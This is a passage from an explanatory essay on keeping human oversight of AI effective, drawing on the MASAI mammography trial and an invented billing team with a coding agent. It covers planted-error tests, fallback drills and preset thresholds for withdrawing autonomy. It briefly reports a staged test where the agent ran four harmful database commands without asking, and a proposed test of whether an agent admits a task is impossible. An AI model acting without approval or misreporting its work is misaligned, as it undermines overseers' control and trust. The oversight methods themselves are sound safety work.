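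One way round this is to hide the AI's result from the radiologists and use it to trigger a second discussion. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. Scans with an AI risk score above a set level went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This worked better than ordinary double reading, but it saves no reading time because both radiologists still read every scan.

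The content of the help matters as well as its timing, as the hints for mathematics students and the quotations for fact-checkers showed. But the quotations stopped helping once the fact-checkers had more practice, so an organisation should retest what its AI system displays as staff gain experience.

Jain and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people often accept an AI's answer because checking it takes more effort than seems worthwhile. If so, making answers easier to check may work better than telling people to be careful. For example, a request to delete a database table could show the date of the last backup and the programs that still read the table.

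Mitchell and colleagues propose that an agent stop before any action with serious consequences until someone has explicitly verified it, perhaps after choosing between several options. They also suggest that the prompt include the question "what evidence would change your mind?" They have not tested either proposal on agents. People who see the same question 200 times a day will soon give it a stock answer, so a team should keep the question for the few actions it can't undo.

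Making those actions reversible is better still. If a deleted table stays recoverable for a week, the programmer has time to notice her mistake and restore the records, even if she approved the request without reading it. This requires storing the data for the extra week, and it doesn't help with actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

### Keeping people in practice

Bainbridge suggested in 1983 that operators run their plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose that people who oversee AI agents regularly work without AI, and rotate between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Both proposals rest mainly on experience in aviation and industrial plants. How much practice a radiologist or programmer needs to stay competent is still unknown.

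A hospital could adapt MASAI's procedure for assigning radiologists to track how well they read without AI. In MASAI, a radiologist rolled a die before each session, then read without AI on a 1 to 3 and with it on a 4 to 6. The hospital could instead switch the AI off only on a 1. Each radiologist would then do about a sixth of her sessions without AI, and the hospital would get a continuing record of unassisted performance that doesn't depend on who volunteers.

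At MASAI's rates, this would add about 13% to the number of readings, but the total would still be 37% lower than if two radiologists read every scan. Radiologists would also find about one fewer cancer for every 4,000 women screened, because the women in those sessions would not benefit from the AI. That is a serious loss to accept for the sake of practice. Radiologists could avoid it by practising on old scans with known diagnoses, although they may read these differently if they know that no patient is waiting. They could also avoid it by reading each new scan without the AI before seeing its marks. MASAI's radiologists did this for scans that scored 8 to 10, but they had already seen the score.

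Simulators let people practise for emergencies that are too rare or dangerous to learn from on the job. For example, a programmer could look for a fault that someone has planted in a copy of the database, without using the agent. This trains the skill of diagnosing faults, which pilots lost sooner than their handling skills. But as Bainbridge pointed out, simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen.

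Trainees need different protection. In MASAI, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. If a hospital applied that rule to every woman screened, newcomers could work only on the scans that get two readers, about 7% of the total, and would see few ordinary scans. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) call the failure to acquire a skill in the first place *never-skilling*. They propose sorting a trainee's tasks by what the trainee can already do and what the AI can do, and reserving some "non-negotiable" tasks for work with human teachers. Nobody has yet tested whether this improves training. The sorting also depends on trainees judging their own ability, and Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students in which at least 95% overestimated how well they had done.

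### Planting known errors

An organisation can check whether people still catch errors by planting some and counting how many they catch. Suppose a team plants 200 faults in its agent's code over several months, and reviewers catch 150, or 75%. If $p$ is the share they catch and $n$ the number planted, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{200}} \approx 0.06$$

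The true rate is therefore probably between 69% and 81%. If the reviewers catch only 130 of the next 200, or 65%, the fall is 10 points, with an interval from about 1 to 19. This is only just enough to rule out chance. Smaller tests can detect only larger falls:

| Errors planted per round | Margin around 75% | Smallest fall from 75% that chance is unlikely to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 points | 18 points |
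| 100 | 8 points | 13 points |
| 200 | 6 points | 9 points |
| 400 | 4 points | 6 points |

Even with 200 errors in each round, the team would have only about a 60% chance of detecting a real drop from 75% to 65%. It would need about 330 errors in each round for an 80% chance.

These numbers make planted errors a poor test of individuals. If ten reviewers each see 20 errors, each reviewer's margin of error is 19 points, so a reviewer who seems careless may just have been unlucky. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may use the results in performance reviews. They also expect people to aim for a good score, for example by learning what planted errors look like. Reporting only the team's result reduces both problems.

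Planting errors also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure. People look harder when they expect to find something, so reviewers who see a fault every day may catch a larger share than they would if real faults appeared once a month. The team should keep planted errors rare, so collecting 200 of them takes a long time. It also has to use the same mix of easy and hard faults each time, and remove any missed ones before they do harm. A hospital can do this by inserting old scans with known cancers as extra cases.

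The same method can test the agent's honesty. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving it a task it can't complete, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether it admits that it can't do it.

### Deciding in advance what happens next

A poor test result is easy to explain away, especially for people who depend on the system. They might say that the planted errors were unusually hard, or that the team was busy that month. An organisation should therefore decide before the test which results will lead to more checking, less autonomy for the AI, or its withdrawal.

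MASAI's researchers expected ordinary reading of mammograms to find about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, and decided that they could stop the trial if AI-supported reading found only 3. They calculated that they needed 80,000 women to rule out a fall that large, and had a count within about a week of extracting the data. They also monitored the recall rate throughout the trial, because a drop below its earlier level could mean that radiologists were missing cancers.

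The limit was lenient. The detection rate could have fallen from 5 to 4 cancers per 1,000 women without reaching it, which would have meant 40 fewer cancers found among 40,000 women. The test of interval cancers was stricter, but its result came years later.

When a team plants errors to test its reviewers, setting a fixed minimum catch rate works better than comparing each round with the previous one. Suppose the team acts whenever reviewers catch fewer than 70% of 200 planted errors. If the true catch rate is still 75%, the team will act needlessly in about one round in 20. If the rate has fallen to 65%, the team will act about 92% of the time. The minimum should depend on how much harm a missed error does, because reviewers who have always caught 75% may never have been good enough.

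Each new version of the AI should be tested too. Lång and colleagues are keeping the trial's mammograms so that researchers can test updated systems on them and compare the results with the known outcomes. A software team could keep a similar collection of old requests, including some where its agent caused harm.

The last measure is to rehearse working without the system. If MASAI's hospital had staffed itself for AI-supported reading, returning to double reading would have required about 80% more readings. It could instead have one radiologist read each scan, which would take slightly less reading than the AI method. This would be tolerable in an emergency but a bad permanent plan, because single reading finds fewer cancers. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, so a hospital that screens 4,000 women a month would find about two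 fewer cancers during a month of single reading.

Rehearsing the fallback plan shows whether it works with the current staff, who may discover that nobody remembers how to assign scans by hand. A one-day rehearsal slows work for that day and won't reveal how a backlog builds up over a month. Other industries use similar drills, but their value for dependence on AI is untested.

### An illustration: a billing team and its coding agent

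The company and figures in this example are invented. Twelve programmers maintain a billing system with a coding agent. The agent writes most changes, and a programmer reviews each one. The agent can also run commands on the live database if someone approves them. The team tested the arrangement at the start and again after a year.

| What the team checked | What it found after a year | Assessment |
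|---|---|---|
| Do reviewers improve the result? | Outside experts re-examined 300 changes. Reviewers had rejected 36, of which 27 were faulty. | Yes |
| Do they rely on the agent selectively? | They caught 130 of 200 planted faults, down from 150. They rejected no more sound changes than before. | Getting worse |
| Can they work without it? | Ten of the 12 found a hidden fault in a copy of the system within an hour. The two newest could not. | Experienced staff can |
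| Do they judge independently? | On one change in ten, reviewers list the risks before they see the agent's summary. Their lists have become more like the agent's. | Unclear |
| Can they prevent harm? | In a staged test with 40 harmful commands, the agent asked about 36 and programmers refused 27. Every refusal worked. | Not reliably |
| Can they stop using it? | During two days without the agent, bills went out on time but work on new features stopped. | Yes |

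The team decided at the start to add a second reviewer for every change to the code that calculates bills if the catch rate was below 70%. The measured rate is now 65%, with a margin of error of about 7 points, so the true rate could still be above 70%. The team adds the second reviewer anyway, because a month of extra reviewing costs less than sending out thousands of wrong bills.

In the staged test, approval prevented 27 of the 40 harmful commands, or 68%, which is too few when one command can destroy every customer's record. Better reviewing might have prevented more, but the agent would still have run four of the commands without asking. The team therefore removes the agent's permission to delete anything from the live database and keeps daily backups that the agent can't reach.

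The two newest programmers now write one change a week without the agent and go through the change with a senior colleague. The reviewers' risk lists may have become more like the agent's because the reviewers have learned from it or because they have stopped thinking for themselves. To find out which, the team asks two programmers from another department, who don't use the agent, to list the risks for the same changes.

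Based on these findings, the team can safely keep using the agent to write code, but not to delete live data. The team will plant another 200 faults over the next six months. If reviewers again catch fewer than 70%, the agent will lose access to the billing code until they catch at least that share.
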